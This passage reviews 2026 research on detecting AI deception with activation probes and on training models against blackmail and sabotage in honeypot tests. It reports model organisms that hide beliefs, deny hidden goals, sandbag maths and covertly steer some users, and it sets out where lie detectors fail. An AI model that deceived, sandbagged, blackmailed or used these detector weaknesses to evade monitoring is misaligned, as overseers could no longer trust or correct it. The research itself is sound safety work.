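Guard models can be trained to cover more kinds of input. *UniGuard* (2026) fine-tunes a small version of Qwen3Guard to represent different kinds of input in a shared way. It reports that the model generalises better to records of agents' actions and to policies beyond the usual list of harms, with no substantial loss on ordinary prompts and answers. Without the two main parts of the new training, the model's F1 score was 13 points lower on average.

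### Lie detectors

A probe for lies can also rely on cues other than the lie itself. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the prompts that told the model to lie used the same template for every subject, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned that template. A stricter test would change the way the model is led to lie.

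In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute made that kind of change. They first tested detectors on prompted lies, in which instructions push a model to answer a trivia question wrongly although it knows the answer. They then trained 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw for researchers to study. One makes up academic citations about AI safety, and another privately assumes that the user is female. Each denies this when asked.

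The study compared three detectors that don't read the model's written reasoning:

- **The Apollo probe** reads the activations over the whole answer.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe**, a new design by Cooney and colleagues, asks the model whether it lied and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- **Unrelated Questions** asks 50 yes/no questions about other things and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards "yes".

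The next table gives the median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
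| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both the scores and the order changed. The Did-You-Lie probe went from last to first by balanced accuracy. Unrelated Questions went from first to last by AUC, so anyone who chose a detector by its AUC on prompted lies would have picked the worst of the three for trained lies.

Cooney and colleagues refitted every detector to every organism using the detector's usual prompted lies, for example about which country a city is in, and never denials of a hidden habit. The results therefore show that detectors fitted to one kind of lie do badly on another, but they don't show how the detectors would rank if researchers could fit them to the new kind.

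The cutoffs explain part of the collapse. With an AUC of 0.75, the Apollo probe still scores a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, yet its decisions are barely better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues had set each detector's cutoff to flag 1% of ordinary answers, which evidently didn't suit the organisms. A cutoff problem had also inflated the probe's original result. Its designers had reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the figure fell to 73% when Cooney and colleagues corrected the calibration code.

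To find out whether the training or the subject of the lies caused the poor results, they also instructed an ordinary model to hide its belief about the user's gender. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions were still near chance, so the new subject was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its weakness on the organisms probably comes from their training.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the organisms' written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies. It had an advantage because the study kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

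Earlier results had also been poor. Cooney and colleagues report that probes like Apollo's and the Unrelated Questions method had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings on *Liars' Bench*, a 2025 test by Kretschmar and colleagues that includes both prompted and trained lies. But some of the models trained to lie for research in this field may not have been lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it or repeat it by reflex, and a detector would then be right not to flag the statement as a lie.

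Cooney and colleagues used indirect tasks to check for real beliefs, such as translating a sentence into French where the word endings depend on the speaker's gender. An older organism that was supposed to believe its user was female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Their own gender organisms acted on the intended belief 60% of the time on one base model and 78% on the other. This is better, but some labels could still be wrong.

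### A detector that carried over

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same organisms and a new one. They trained probes on 163,000 transcripts from 28 families of data. About half of the transcripts contain a falsehood and the rest are honest, and a reader can nearly always tell which from the transcript alone. For instance, if the model has just given a wrong answer, its claim that the answer was accurate is false. But a transcript alone may not show whether a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal, because a model without one could truthfully say the same thing.

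The trained probes mostly worked when transferred to other test sets. Their AUC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight model organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at maths. The probes also detected false answers on politically sensitive questions from models developed in China, with an AUC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model.

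The evidence that the variety of the training data explains this result is mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a baseline that needs no training, in which they asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probability of an admission with that of a denial. Its median AUC on the organisms was 0.913, against 0.908 for their most flexible probe. A good follow-up question may therefore explain much of the probe's performance. Cooney and colleagues had also tried training the Apollo probe on more varied data, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. A direct test of whether variety helps would be to train the same probe on one family of data, then on seven, then on all 28, with the total number of transcripts held constant.

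Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe didn't really fail on the maths organism, because the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. When they first put an example of the bad behaviour in the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, and they cross-checked it with another tool for reading activations. But Cooney and colleagues had found that, on 94% of new maths questions, their maths organisms reasoned about underperforming, so the models clearly had access to the belief in some contexts. A detector that works only after the model has been shown an example of its hidden behaviour would be of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know what that behaviour is.

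The new organism, which steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaves normally with free users, raises the same problem. At the same false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. If the model has no goal of promoting the provider when it talks to free users, the probe's results are correct for both groups, but anyone who tests the model only as a free user would wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

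The best probe may also depend on the type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single one improved the AUC by only 0.032 over the baseline. Picking the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. This larger gain has the same weakness as the gain from giving each BCI user their own pipeline, because it depends on choosing in hindsight. However, on synthetic data, probes chosen in advance for a known type of deception often beat the baseline, so some of the gain is probably real.

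### Training a model to behave

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Anthropic's models to avoid serious misbehaviour. Its main tests were "honeypots", fictional situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them.

| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
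|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, model behaves well and explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training looks quite unlike the test. It still matched the results of 28 times as much training on near-copies of the test.

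The two best methods performed equally well on the honeypots but differed on a broader automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on similar honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. A developer who looked only at the honeypots would have had no reason apart from cost to prefer either method. The audit tested the same trained models in new situations, so this is a failure of trained-model transfer, though not a full reversal. It shows that methods can tie on a familiar test and still differ in ways that matter.

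Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on similar honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on those honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Developers also can't expect training on just any ethical advice to work. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the honeypots, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data against the honeypots, so the best result, 1%, may be slightly too low. The audit is less affected by this problem.

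Other kinds of training carried over as well. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories were about blackmail. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of software tools to ordinary chat training. The tools were of no use for the task, but the model's behaviour in the honeypots improved a little faster. They think variety in the training data is important for making good behaviour generalise.

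These successes seem rare. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who found a few kinds of training that carry over after more obvious ones had failed. Both accounts come from Anthropic, seven months apart.

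Safety methods tuned on public benchmarks can also work on other tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. Claude repeatedly adjusted its methods to raise scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods also helped on a held-out benchmark and in audits with longer conversations. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, but that comparison used the benchmarks Claude had been working on.

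The methods may have transferred better partly because Claude had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, so a trick that works on only one test would help much less. For privacy, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) lists three benchmarks. The audits were probably also easier to pass than the test in *Teaching Claude Why*, if they looked mainly for the kind of misbehaviour that the training had targeted.

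The methods still worked when Chen, Wen and Kirchner used them on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is close to method transfer in the BCI sense, because a training method has to be applied afresh to each model. But the result shows only that the winning methods still help on larger models, not that they still beat the runners-up.
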